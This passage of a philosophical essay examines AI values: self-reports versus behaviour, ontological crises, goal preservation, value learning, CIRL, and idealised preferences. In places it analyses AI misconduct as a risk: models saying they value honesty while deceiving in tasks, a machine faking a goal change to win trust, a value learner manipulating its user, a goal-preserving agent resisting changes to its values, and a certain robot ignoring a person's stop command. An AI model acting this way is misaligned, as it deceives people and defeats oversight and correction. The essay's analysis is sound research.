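The model could have called itself bold without examining itself. Training may have strengthened a general association with risk, which affected both its choices and the words it used about itself. In that case, the description would be accurate but not based on anything like Katherine's inference. The experiments also concerned recently trained habits, and a model that habitually picks risky options does not necessarily value risk-taking for its own sake.

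Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering* (2025), studied choices instead of self-descriptions. They asked models which outcome they preferred in each of many pairs, then looked for a utility function that fitted the answers. Larger models had fewer circular preferences, and a utility function fitted their choices better. *Utility Engineering* concludes that value systems emerge in models as they grow more capable.

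Coherent answers are evidence that the models weren't choosing at random. However, most of these choices were hypothetical, so they were a kind of statement, and a model could state consistent preferences but act differently when carrying out a task. The basic method also made the model pick one of two outcomes, which makes it hard to distinguish a weak preference from none.

Other researchers have found much less stability. *Alignment Revisited* (Zhuojun Gu, Quan Wang and Shuchu Han, 2025) compared the general principles that models endorsed with the options they picked in specific situations, and found that small changes to a prompt's wording could often reverse a model's choice. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, 2025) examined attempts to measure models' cultural values with surveys, and found that the models' apparent preferences varied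 a great deal with how researchers presented the questions.

If a model endorses honesty in conversation but deceives people in a task, it may be wrong about itself, or it may only be repeating what its developers trained it to say. If small changes in wording reverse both its statements and its choices, it may have no settled preference to report. The case for error would be stronger if a model behaved the same way across many tasks and wordings but consistently described itself as doing the opposite, even though nobody had trained it to say so.

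## What happens to an agent's values when its picture of the world proves false?

An agent can describe its values accurately and act on them, yet still value something that does not exist. A missionary may want above all to save people's souls, then become convinced that nobody has a soul. A saver may go without for decades to benefit her future self, then decide that no single self lasts from youth to old age. A judge may think that criminals deserve to suffer because they acted freely, then conclude that nobody has free will. The man who honoured an ancestor who never lived had to remove one person from his picture of the world, whereas the missionary has to remove the whole kind of thing that her most important value was about.

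An agent's ontology is its inventory of what exists. When an agent replaces its ontology, its old goal can lose its clear meaning. De Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. He gives the example of a machine that must keep a region at a certain temperature and understands temperature as the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model without atoms, its utility function no longer assigns a number to anything, so the machine cannot plan until it has new numbers.

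A designer could avoid the problem by making the agent care only about its own inputs, which stay the same whatever it believes about their causes. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, does this by trying to maximise the readings on a reward channel. De Blanc rejects the approach because people build machines to change the world, and a machine might learn to manipulate the reward signal that stands in for those changes. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI to a wider class of utility functions, which can score any history of actions and observations. These functions still score the agent's history, such as a record of thermometer readings, rather than the actual temperature of the room.

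### Translating a utility function

De Blanc's method translates each state of the new model into states of the old one. A new state may have no exact counterpart, so the translation gives the probability that it corresponds to each old state. The agent then values the new state at the average of the old utilities, weighted by those probabilities: U<sub>new</sub>(s) = Σ<sub>t</sub> φ(t|s) × U<sub>old</sub>(t), where φ(t|s) is the probability that new state s corresponds to old state t.

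To find a good translation, a program searches for two, one from the old model to the new and one from the new to the old, and tests them together. It translates a state of the new model into the old model, predicts there what some action would do, and translates the result back. That result should be as close as possible to what the new model predicts directly. The program runs the same test starting from the old model, and also checks that translated states lead the agent to expect the same observations. It then adjusts the translations to reduce the total error.

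De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. The agent can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It wants to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares. The table shows the best translation from ten runs of the program. The last column applies the same translation to a different set of utilities, to show what happens to a square that has no exact counterpart.

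| New square | Corresponding old square | Utility if only the right end matters | Utility if the old squares were worth 0, 4, 8 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | about 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 10 |

The agent should still stand at the right end, as most people would expect. But de Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It handles only models with a finite number of states, it takes too much computing for large ones, and it assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same. The program also converged on different translations depending on where it started.

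The corridor is an easy case because most of the old picture was right. Suppose the missionary's old model has two states that look alike, one in which a person's soul is saved and one in which it is lost. Preaching saves a lost soul, and nothing else changes a soul's state. Her new model replaces both states with a single one. In the old model, she may preach or not preach to someone who is saved or lost, and in three of these four cases the soul ends up saved. The translation with the smallest error therefore treats the new state as three-quarters saved whether or not she preaches, so her concern for souls will never affect another choice. The method makes her indifferent, but it takes no account of why she cared about souls or whether people still have whatever she cared about.

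### Rescuing the utility function

In the Arbital entry *Rescuing the utility function*, Yudkowsky suggests that if something we value turns out to consist of something other than we thought, we should by default go on valuing it in that form.

Yudkowsky imagines people who value warmth for its own sake and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Picturing particles doesn't give them a warm feeling, so they might despair and say that heat doesn't exist. He thinks they would be confusing a discovery in physics with a claim about value that they don't have to accept, that heat is worth having only if it is a basic ingredient of the universe. Hot water contains real heat, just as a sock made entirely of threads is still a sock. He would say the same to someone who thinks happiness is worthless because it is just neurons firing.

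Yudkowsky admits that consistency does not require this response. The people who valued warmth could stop caring about it or value the motion of particles, and they would be equally consistent either way. He can only appeal to their sense, while they are still confused, that it would be foolish to end up valuing nothing. Street tests values only by whether they cohere, so on her view this suggests that an ontological crisis can have several outcomes, none of them mistaken.

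The rule is harder to apply when the agent has built a theory around its original feelings. Suppose the people had believed that heat was a fluid called caloric and that this fluid made warmth good. Yudkowsky suggests that when they learn caloric doesn't exist, they go back to the feelings about warmth that came before the theory. It would be silly to value the nearest thing to caloric instead, perhaps electricity. Similarly, someone who thinks goodness is whatever God wants and then stops believing in God could go back to their feelings about kindness and cruelty.

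Going back may also discard something good. The belief that God created all souls equal helped turn people against slavery, and someone who gave up every conviction with a false belief in its history might lose some of their best ones. Yudkowsky also imagines aliens who instinctively treat their Hive Queen's commands as right because they feel she knows everything. If they find out that she doesn't, they have no earlier feelings to go back to.

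The missionary could ask what she cared about in the people she tried to save. If it was their capacity to love and suffer, they still have it. But nothing in her new picture of the world corresponds to eternal life in heaven, so she may have to accept that she cannot have part of what she wanted.

A machine with the same goal might not have a crisis. Its utility function could already cover worlds with and without heaven, and assign zero to every world without it. Even if the machine came to think that heaven had only a one-in-a-million chance of existing, it would go on acting as if heaven existed, because its utility would be zero otherwise, whatever it did.

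### Is there always a natural translation?

Jessica Taylor, who proposed the obliqueness thesis, doubts that an agent can always carry its old values over to a new ontology. She argues that more intelligent agents adopt more realistic ontologies, and that values stated in the old terms fit the new ones only after unnatural adjustments. She thinks that even paperclips are a natural category mainly for minds of roughly human intelligence. She finds de Blanc's solution unsatisfying, but says a better one would change her mind. If she is right, engineers could not simply make an agent more intelligent and leave its values as they were, as the strong form of the orthogonality thesis seems to allow.

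Paperclips seem a poor example of a value that is lost when an agent's picture of the world proves false. A physicist who thinks that the world consists of quantum fields can still count the paperclips in a drawer. A category can be useful without being basic, and a machine could keep it while revising its physics. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) suggests that designers describe the objects that matter and have the agent look for whatever fits the description in each model it learns, instead of translating from an old model. This could work for paperclips, but an agent that valued souls might find nothing that fits the description.

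In AXRP's interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong says that a car painted a slightly different colour is obviously still a car, but that after an extreme change of ontology it can be "really not clear what to do". Taylor's objection is therefore most convincing for values that depended on a thoroughly mistaken theory.

People get through such changes fairly well. *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises* (2016) attributes this to their not having a single fixed utility function. They look at things differently in different moods and roles, so when a belief proves false, some of their concerns survive and the rest adjust. The essay infers that any mind able to do pioneering science must let its values drift, and that a machine rigid enough to keep wanting only paperclips would never understand the world well enough to be very dangerous. But the example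 of the physicist with the drawer suggests that a mind can make great discoveries without losing track of paperclips. The essay also accepts that a machine whose values drifted might end up with equally alien and dangerous ones.

### Can learning bring values closer together?

If an old value has several reasonable translations, agents who learn the same facts could end up with values that are more alike or less alike than before. The AI researcher Richard Ngo gives an example of each in *Science-informed normativity*.

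Ngo imagines an egoist, who cares only about her own pleasure, and a utilitarian, who cares equally about everyone's. Both come to accept Parfit's view that personal identity is a matter of degree. On this view, links such as memory and character connect a woman to the person she will be in forty years, and these links can be stronger or weaker. The utilitarian has little to revise, because he never cared whose pleasure it was. But the egoist can no longer rely on a sharp line between herself and everyone else. Ngo thinks a reasonable egoist would begin to care somewhat about people who are partly her, which would bring her values closer to the utilitarian's.

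If her links to herself at eighty are weak, she might instead care less about her old age and no more than before about anyone else. That would make her less like the utilitarian, who cares about the old woman as much as about anybody. Parfit's view removes the sharp line between her and other people, but it does not determine whether she should care more about others or less about her future self.

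In Ngo's other example, two people think it wrong to coerce anyone. Both then come to see their own minds as collections of parts that want different things, such as a career, friendships and a clear conscience. One decides that it is also coercion when the conscience bullies the other parts with guilt, and tries to stop it. The other continues to object only to coercion between people. They began with nearly the same value and learned the same thing, but now they disagree about how to live.

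Ngo suggests asking how far people's values would converge as their ontologies improved, instead of asking whether moral facts exist. Anyone could avoid converging by pretending to hold their old beliefs, so he counts only reasonable revisions. He thinks most people would call it irrational to say that souls are a meaningless concept and that one still values them. But people may also disagree about what is reasonable. Ngo replies that standards of rationality might converge too as people learn more. He is more optimistic about this than about morality, because mathematical results such as money-pump arguments already constrain what counts as rational. However, those results do not rule out any single terminal value, so the egoist could not use them to choose between possible revisions.

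### Would an agent give up a mistaken goal?

Bostrom argues that an agent will normally try to keep its terminal values because, as Dung said, a machine that stopped wanting paperclips would make fewer of them. He thinks keeping its goal matters more to a software agent than surviving, because a copy with the same goal could carry on the work.

This argument is much less helpful in an ontological crisis. The missionary cannot ask which new goal would save the most souls if she thinks souls do not exist. Bostrom says in a note that an agent might restate its goal to suit a new ontology, but the agent cannot work out which restatement would preserve the goal just from wanting to preserve it.

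He also describes four situations in which an agent might change its terminal values deliberately:

- Others can see what its goals are. For example, it might adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that they will trust it.
- Others care what its goals are, and it wants to please or frustrate them.
- It has a goal about its own goals, such as becoming the kind of agent that compassion moves.
- Part of its utility function takes up more memory than it is worth, because that part will probably never affect a decision.

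A machine that was certain there were no souls might delete its goal of saving them, but it would do so to free up memory rather than to correct an error.

People seem less protective of their values than Bostrom's machines. He suggests that this is often because they don't know exactly what their values are and want more accurate beliefs about them. When Katherine realises that she wants to relive her son's childhood, not have a second child, she changes her mind about what she wants, but she may have had that desire all along. Bostrom contrasts this with someone who decides to have a child without much liking children, expecting to love the child for its own sake once it is born. That person chooses to acquire a new terminal value. They may want to become someone who cares about another person in that way, or want to be a parent and accept that their values will change as a result.

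*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) proves that, under broad conditions, an agent that is unsure about its values should expect to benefit from clarifying them before it acts. Suppose a woman values an evening out and an evening at home at 5 each. She expects that if she thinks about it, she will distinguish two kinds of evening out, one worth 7 to her and one worth 3, but she can't yet tell which is which. If she goes out without thinking about it, she can expect a value of 5 on average. If she thinks first, she can choose the better kind and expect 7, so she should think first if the time and effort reduce that value by less than 2.

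The proof assumes that she does not expect thinking to change, on average, how much she values an evening out, and that she thinks the finer options might differ in value. A machine that already has an exact definition of a paperclip, and cares about nothing else, has no such uncertainty. The theorem also concerns agents that draw finer distinctions than before, whereas the missionary has lost a distinction she relied on.

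### Changing a goal to influence others

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) develops Bostrom's point about goals that others can see. It argues that a machine may serve its old goal better by adopting a new one, because other agents may respond to the goal itself. If they do, the machine might not get the same result by keeping its old goal and taking the actions the new one would lead to.

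Suppose a machine that wants paperclips promises to reward Alice if she treats it well. Once she has, it gains nothing by paying her. Alice foresees this and treats it badly. If the machine visibly rewrites its utility function so that it hates breaking promises, she will believe the promise, and the machine may end up with more paperclips even after paying her. This works only if the machine cares how others treat it and they can observe at least part of its utility function. The machine would do better still if it could fake the change, so others will want proof.

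Such changes can lead a machine to hate what it once wanted. Suppose the machine forms an alliance with one that wants thumbtacks, and both agree to value paperclips and thumbtacks equally. They then meet a powerful third machine that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its goal. By their new values, the extra thumbtacks they could make in peace might outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so they agree. The first machine now hates paperclips, although it chose each step. It could have prevented this by adding a rule against any later change that would be a loss by the standard of its original goal. But its ally would trust it less if a later change could easily erase the machine's new liking for thumbtacks.

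Miller and colleagues also consider extreme competition, in which many machines with the same technology fight over scarce resources, cannot agree to limit the fighting, and die if they fall slightly behind. Each machine can gain a small advantage by giving up a little more of its original goal to become a better ally or a more frightening enemy. The survivors would keep almost nothing of their original goals, and might all have nearly the same utility function. Miller and colleagues stress that this is only a possibility, since aggressive machines might, for example, do well among passive ones but badly among each other, so that a mixture of the two survived.

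Land also expected competition to shape what machines want, but on this account it does so only while a machine has rivals it must fear or persuade. A machine that quickly became more powerful than everyone else would have little reason to change what it wants. The machines that do change give up some of their concern for paperclips because they expect to get more paperclips by doing so, not because they have found out that valuing paperclips was a mistake.

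### Goals that refer to something undiscovered

Miller and colleagues mention a machine that wants one thing if an unproved mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false. A proof could completely change what this machine does without changing its utility function. Designers could use the same structure to give a machine a goal such as "do what is good" or "do what Ruth wants". The machine could then be wrong about what would satisfy its goal, and it would have a reason to find out. If a paperclip maximiser is told that its designers wanted something else, it has no reason to stop making paperclips. A machine whose goal is to do what its designers want would treat the same news as a correction, and wanting to preserve its goal would give it a reason to accept that correction.

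The goal "Do what is good" works only if "good" refers to something. If moral realism is true, there are moral facts for the machine to discover, but its designers must still make sure it looks for them. Clarke-Doane's example of communities that use "ought" for different properties would become a practical problem, because a machine could learn everything about the wrong property. If there are no moral facts, the machine is in the missionary's position, and its crisis is about goodness itself. A goal that refers to what people want avoids this difficulty, but it requires a fact about what they want, and sometimes there may be no definite one.

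Daniel Dewey proposed machines of this type in 2011 and called them value learners. As LessWrong's *value learning* explains, he replaced the single utility function with a pool of possible ones, each with a probability. The machine updates these probabilities as it acts and observes. According to *Value learners & wireheading*, it evaluates each possible future using the probabilities it would assign in that future.

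That essay uses the example of a drone delivering a sandwich, to which we can add numbers. The drone thinks there is a 60% chance that you want the sandwich at work and a 40% chance that you want it at home, and it scores 1 for delivering to the right place. Flying straight to your workplace has an expected utility of 0.6. If the drone can ask you first, which lowers its score by 0.1, and you will answer truthfully, asking has an expected utility of 0.9, so it asks.

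But suppose that flights to your home succeed only half the time. Asking is now worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.7. If the drone could ask in a way that made you say "work" whatever you wanted, and still counted your answer as reliable evidence, it would expect 0.9 and so have a reason to manipulate you. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, works out when agents that learn their values have such a motive, and describes an "indifferent" agent that does not. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) warns that a machine that is supposed to keep improving its utility function may calculate that stopping the improvements would better serve its present one, which is Bostrom's argument for goal preservation again.

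### Learning from a person who is trying to teach

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats learning what someone wants as a game between a person and a robot. Both players receive the person's reward, but at first only the person knows what earns it. If she wants coffee in the morning, the robot should want her to have coffee, not want coffee for itself. Its goal throughout is to maximise her reward, and only its beliefs about what that involves change.

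In one example, a woman values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. She makes two items while a robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52, and the robot initially treats every value of θ as equally likely.

If the woman ignored the robot, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04 to her. If the robot inferred only that θ is above 0.5, it would estimate θ at 0.75 on average and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gets only 1 from her own work, but the robot can infer that she values the two about equally. It then makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her, so she loses 0.04 from her own work and gains 3.2 from the robot's. Earlier methods assumed that people behave as they would if no robot were watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that behaving this way is not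 always the best way for a person to teach.

Solving such games took a great deal of computation. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) reduced this exponentially and dropped the assumption that the person is fully rational. Later work has tried to learn more than a single score for each outcome. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates how well an option serves each value from how an agent combines its values. For instance, a traveller who cares most about efficiency might still prefer a less efficient route because it serves their other values better.

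*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that a utility function loses the structure of human values, and that machines need to represent why people value an outcome as well as how much. Representing these reasons would help in an ontological crisis. A machine that represented only how highly the missionary ranked saved souls could not predict what she would want after losing her faith. If it also represented the concern about people's suffering that had motivated her, it could make a reasonable guess.

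### When deference ends

A machine that is learning what a person wants has a reason to defer to her, because her words and actions are evidence about its goal. Critics object that this reason disappears once the machine has learned all it can. Bostrom notes that, in standard models, information has no value to an agent if it will never affect the agent's decisions. If nothing the person could say would change the machine's estimate of what she wants, the machine gains nothing by listening when she tells it to stop.

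This may be harmless if the robot has learned correctly, since it will stop whenever she really wants it to. But it could become certain of something false. Suppose the woman wants a clear desk, and the robot's designers considered only paperclips and staples. The robot will settle on some value of θ and keep covering her desk with office supplies. If she protests, it can interpret the protest only as more evidence about θ or as a mistake. A robot that allows for human irrationality is better at interpreting ordinary errors, but it can also dismiss her protest more easily.

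The robot's designers could reserve some probability for values they had not thought of. The robot would still need to know what would count as evidence for those values, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem suggests that it could not work this out from behaviour alone. Alternatively, the designers could make the robot stop on command whatever it believed about her wishes. Obedience would then be a further terminal value instead of a result of the robot's uncertainty about its goal, and the designers would have to specify it correctly from the start.

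## Are an agent's real values the ones it would hold after ideal reflection?

A robot could learn exactly what a woman wants and still serve her badly, because she may want things she would reject if she knew more or thought longer. Many philosophers have therefore tied what is good for a person to what an improved version of that person would want. On most of these theories, the improved version's desires set the standard for that person alone, but Smith also required the desires of all rational agents to converge.

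### Advice from a better-informed self

We might define what is good for a person as whatever they would want if they knew all the facts, but this doesn't quite work. The definition handles Williams's man who mistook petrol for gin, since he would not want the drink if he knew what it was. An essay co-written by the LessWrong user crazy88 gives a counterexample. If a man wants to see a film, it would be good for him to look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of him would have no desire to look it up because he would already know.

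Peter Railton avoided this problem in 1986 by treating the informed self as an adviser. The adviser has full and vivid knowledge of the person and their circumstances, and makes no mistakes in reasoning or in choosing means. On his account, a person's good is what the adviser would want the actual person to want, given that person's situation. The adviser would want the man to check the film times.

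David Lewis proposed in 1989 that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. Those conditions require imagining fully and accurately what the thing would be like, but not knowing every fact. For Lewis, to value something is to want to want it. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, describe Mary, who wants cake but wishes she didn't. In Lewis's sense, she desires the cake without valuing it.

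Imagination matters because people can go wrong even when they have all the relevant information. *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith 2021) describes Denny, who knows that $10,000 could either buy him a grand piano or save several people from malaria. He is inclined to buy the piano, but he would want to donate the money if he vividly imagined what saving those people meant. On both theories, Denny can be mistaken about what is worth wanting, even though the standard comes from his own dispositions. If Caligula would still love torture however much he learned and imagined, he would not be making this kind of mistake.

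### Why trust the improved self?

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asked why theories that base value on what people would want after ideal reflection set aside what they actually want. If we want to know the time, it makes sense to check that a watch has a good battery, because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were simply whatever the watch showed, a new battery could not make it more accurate. Improving people's wants would likewise make sense if their wants were a way of detecting independent facts about value, but these theories deny that such facts exist.

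In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) answers that there are other facts to get right, namely what the options would be like. To find out which flavour of ice cream someone likes best, we might clean their palate between samples and vary the order, so that a lingering taste of toothpaste doesn't spoil the first one. We can do this without assuming that any flavour is the correct favourite. Similarly, a woman may long to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing how badly they would get on. Sobel thinks that, in a sense, she does not desire the marriage as it would really be.

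That is a good reason to give the adviser information and experience, but it less clearly justifies other improvements, such as making the adviser more consistent or less biased. Carlsmith describes Betty, who is passionate about a cause but would reject her passion if she realised that it came from wanting to impress a friend. She might already know exactly what working for the cause would be like. Dorsey argues that both critics and defenders of idealisation have overlooked how much its roles in such theories can differ.

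### What "right" refers to

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, when the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's "volition" is for box B, because he would ask for that one if he knew where the diamond was. Extrapolating someone's volition means working out what they would want after improvements such as learning where the diamond is.

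Ideal reflection can correct more than simple factual mistakes. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting other people, but his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and if his hatred faded, he would be horrified by his plan. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* uses this idea to explain what "right" means. It holds that people who ask what is right are asking for the result of a calculation, which works out how their current way of making decisions would develop if they knew more, considered more arguments and understood themselves better. The calculation also includes their own standards for telling a valid argument from something that merely changes their minds, such as a spinning pattern of pixels that hacks the brain.

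Yudkowsky's essay *The Meaning of Right* offers a simpler case, in which people cannot count but their brains automatically sort groups of objects by the remainder after dividing by five. A group of 17 looks to them like a group of 2. The remainder has a correct value, which these people could get wrong, even though it is not a label attached to the objects. Yudkowsky thinks that "right" refers to a much longer calculation of the same general kind, which includes such things as whether everyone survived and how many people are happy.

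We can add aliens who sort groups by the remainder after dividing by seven, so they would put 17 with 3. They would not be disagreeing with the people who divide by five, even if both used the same word for their remainders. If a pill made those people divide by seven instead, dividing 17 by five would still leave 2.

Arbital makes the same point about a pill that makes someone want to commit murder. Murder would not become right for the person who took it, because "right" would still refer to the original calculation, and only the person's wants would have changed. A simpler theory, based on what an improved version of the person after the pill would want, might imply that the pill had made murder good for them.

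People can therefore make moral mistakes. Someone can divide a pie unfairly without anyone noticing, and people who once approved of slavery could have been wrong about it. A paperclip maximiser makes no such mistake, because it acts on a different calculation and isn't trying to work out what is right.

Arbital calls this view a form of moral realism, since what is right does not change when people's opinions or desires do. Some readers call it relativism because of how "right" gets its meaning. On Arbital's account, the calculation is fixed separately for each person at each moment, so two people might mean different things by the word. Suppose two people disagree about abortion, and no fact or argument could change either one's mind. Parfit would say that at least one of them is wrong. On Yudkowsky's theory, they may be doing different calculations and both getting the correct result,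 like the people and the aliens looking at 17 objects. Yudkowsky could answer that human brains are similar enough for most people to share most of the calculation, but that is an empirical claim.

Both labels fit part of the theory. A calculation's implications for an action do not depend on anyone's wants, but which calculation the word "right" refers to depends on the speaker's mind. Clarke-Doane's question about "ought" and "ought-twin" arises here too, since someone who knew the results of both the human and the alien calculations would still have to decide which to act on. In *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky says that he would try to save lives "even if there were no morality". This suggests he would decide based on what he cares about, whatever "right" refers to.

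### Could one adviser understand every life?

Railton's adviser has to know what each possible life would be like. In the 1990s, Sobel and the philosopher Connie Rosati doubted that anyone could. Sobel's example is a first kiss. Someone who has already kissed many people can no longer find out what kissing a particular person would be like as a first kiss. So an adviser who tried out all the possible first kisses one after another would experience only one of them as a first kiss.

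The adviser could perhaps forget each life before trying the next, and recover all the memories at the end. crazy88's essay sets out Sobel's objections to this and to the adviser theory in general. Remembering a monk's life from a gambler's point of view may be very different from living it. The process might drive the adviser mad. Having known a far better existence, the adviser might think the actual person would be better off dead, much as we might think the same of ourselves if we had severe brain damage. Because people's outlooks change, a woman would have a different adviser at 20 than at 50, and the two might disagree.

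Some comparisons are easy, however. In a comment on *Against utilitarianism*, a LessWrong post by the writer Gwern about Sobel's argument, a reader compares a day spent with a good book to a day spent being beaten up by angry baboons. We don't have to live both to know which is better. The post says that Sobel's argument depends on requiring the adviser never to make a mistake, which may be more than any method of judging lives can achieve. Another reader suggests that if some well-informed versions of a person recommend one life and others recommend another, we can accept that neither life is better, just as we accept that some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald.

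crazy88's essay considers replacing the single adviser with a parliament. It would consist of simulated versions of the person who had developed in different ways, and who would vote and trade with each other. No member would have to live every life, but none would be able to compare their own life with all the others either. If most ways of developing led to madness, a parliament chosen at random would be mostly mad. The essay suggests that this might still be good enough to help a machine learn roughly what someone values, whereas a theory of what value is has to give a plausible answer in every case.

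In *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, Fumagalli (2025) defends theories of this type, with qualifications, against the most influential objections in economics and the philosophy of science.

### When the order of two arguments decides the result

Someone who perfectly understood every option might still not have a single set of improved preferences. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist imagines a person who will prefer being unmarried if they marry, and being married if they don't. They can know this in advance and still have no stable preference to guide their choice.

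Arguments can have a similar effect. Suppose Maya gives a benefit to a stranger half the weight of the same benefit to her daughter, so that strangers have a weight of 0.5. There are two arguments that she hasn't heard:

- The distance argument says that she would ruin an expensive coat to save a child drowning in front of her, and that a child's being far away makes no difference. It persuades her only if strangers already have a weight of at least 0.4, and it raises that weight to 0.9.
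- The love argument says that devotion to particular people gives life its meaning, and that nobody can be devoted to everyone. It persuades her only if strangers have a weight of at most 0.6, and it lowers that weight to 0.1.

| Order | Weight at the start | After the first argument | After the second argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, then love | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Love, then distance | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

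In each case the first argument moves Maya so far that the second no longer persuades her. Hearing either argument again changes nothing, so both results are stable. In both cases she ends with the same information and follows the same rule of accepting an argument only if its conclusion is not too far from what she already thinks. If she considered both arguments at once with a weight of 0.5, she would find both persuasive and would need a further rule for combining them.

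Suppose she must choose between a gift worth 4 to her daughter and one worth 10 to strangers. She currently values the strangers' gift at 0.5 × 10 = 5, so she would choose it. If she hears the distance argument first, she will value it at 9 and make the same choice. If she hears the love argument first, she will value it at 1 and choose the gift to her daughter.

If a coin toss will decide the order, should Maya reflect before choosing? By London and Mohseni's theorem, agents should expect to gain from clarifying their values if they don't expect their valuations to change on average. Maya seems to satisfy that condition, because 0.9 and 0.1 average 0.5. If reflection reveals how much strangers really matter to her, she can expect 9 half the time and 4 the other half, an average of 6.5, compared with 5 if she chooses now.

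But perhaps the arguments just change what she wants. Judged by her present values, the choice she makes after reflecting will be worth 5 half the time and 4 the other half, for an average of 4.5, so she would do better not to reflect. Someone who thinks that her improved wants define her real values will say that reflection reveals those values, but in her case they would then depend on the coin.

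The numbers in this example are invented, and real people might be less sensitive to order, especially if they had centuries to think. Muehlhauser and Helm expect reflection to bring at least some people's values closer together. For example, the desires of someone who wants to worship Jesus and someone who wants to worship Allah might become more alike if both learned that neither exists. But weighing a daughter against strangers is different from learning a fact like that, and Maya and her possible future selves don't disagree about any facts.

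### Choosing how to idealise

Maya would know which result to trust if one order of arguments were ideal. But Carlsmith argues that there are many ways to idealise a person, which may give different results, and that choosing between them involves the values that idealisation was supposed to determine.

Carlsmith points out that a being with full information would be very unlike any human, even though full information looks like the least controversial improvement. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with intricate machines that bounce light around. The machines compute something humans have no concept of, and they are probably not conscious. This being insists that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. It might have found something precious or lost touch with everything the original Carlsmith cared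 about.

If a paperclip maximiser's program stored its goal separately from its knowledge, we could add to its knowledge and check that the goal stayed the same. Muehlhauser and Helm suggest that the part of the human brain that plans ahead may similarly contain a fairly consistent utility function, though cruder habits often override it. However, they favour this part because they think people would endorse its judgments on reflection, so we would still have to say what kind of reflection counts.

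More information also leaves some conflicts unresolved. If Hume was right that facts alone cannot determine which ends people should have, knowing every fact will not settle how Maya should weigh her daughter against strangers. The circumstances in which she reflects might also affect what she comes to value. If she could pause the world and think in comfort for a thousand years, she might never feel the urgency that leads people to devote their lives to helping others.

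Maya could instead use whatever method of reflection she favours now. Carlsmith objects that people are often as torn about methods as about anything else. This approach would also make her present opinion about methods the one thing she could not be wrong about. If her favourite method would make her stop loving her daughter, she might reasonably conclude that the method was flawed.

She also cannot choose the method she would favour after ideal reflection, because she would first have to know what ideal reflection is. Nor is it enough that she would approve of a method after using it, because that test is too easy to pass. She might hear the distance argument first and end up caring a great deal about strangers, or hear the love argument first and end up caring mainly about her daughter. Either way, she will be glad she heard the arguments in that order. As Carlsmith says, even someone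 brainwashed into wanting paperclips might approve of the brainwashing.

### Living with more than one answer

One reply is to accept that a person may have several sets of ideal values and look for what they agree on. If the strangers' gift were worth 50, Maya would value it at 45 after hearing the arguments in one order and at 5 after hearing them in the other. Either way she would prefer it to the gift worth 4 to her daughter, so refusing it would be a mistake. Carlsmith similarly thinks that devoting his life to eating bricks would be a mistake, because none of his remotely plausible ideal selves would want that.

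Yudkowsky suggests being particularly careful when the ideal selves are hard to predict or understand. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody can grasp today. He thinks this might be a good reason to stop people from destroying all the cheesecakes, but not to make everyone fill their lives with them. He would more readily let distant selves veto things that people would later regret than let them demand something new.

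Another reply gives present attitudes more weight. Yudkowsky thinks that in ordinary life, if Fred has heard an argument and still disagrees, his friends should not override him by appealing to what he would want on reflection. A person could also reflect in small steps, taking each one only if they approve of it. But small steps can add up to a large change, and people whose present attitudes are cruel or confused may refuse the steps that would improve them. How cautious someone should be may depend on how settled their values are. Someone with no firm views about helping strangers has little to lose by reflecting freely, while someone already sure that she should help them risks giving up something she cares about because of the order in which she heard two arguments.

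Carlsmith prefers to treat reflection partly as a choice. He describes a friend who worried that his ideal self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith replies that the friend is free to reject that self, because what someone would become under certain conditions is just another fact about them, and they still have to decide how to respond to it. On this view, a person can consult their ideal selves as advisers and trust them to different degrees, but isn't bound by any of them.

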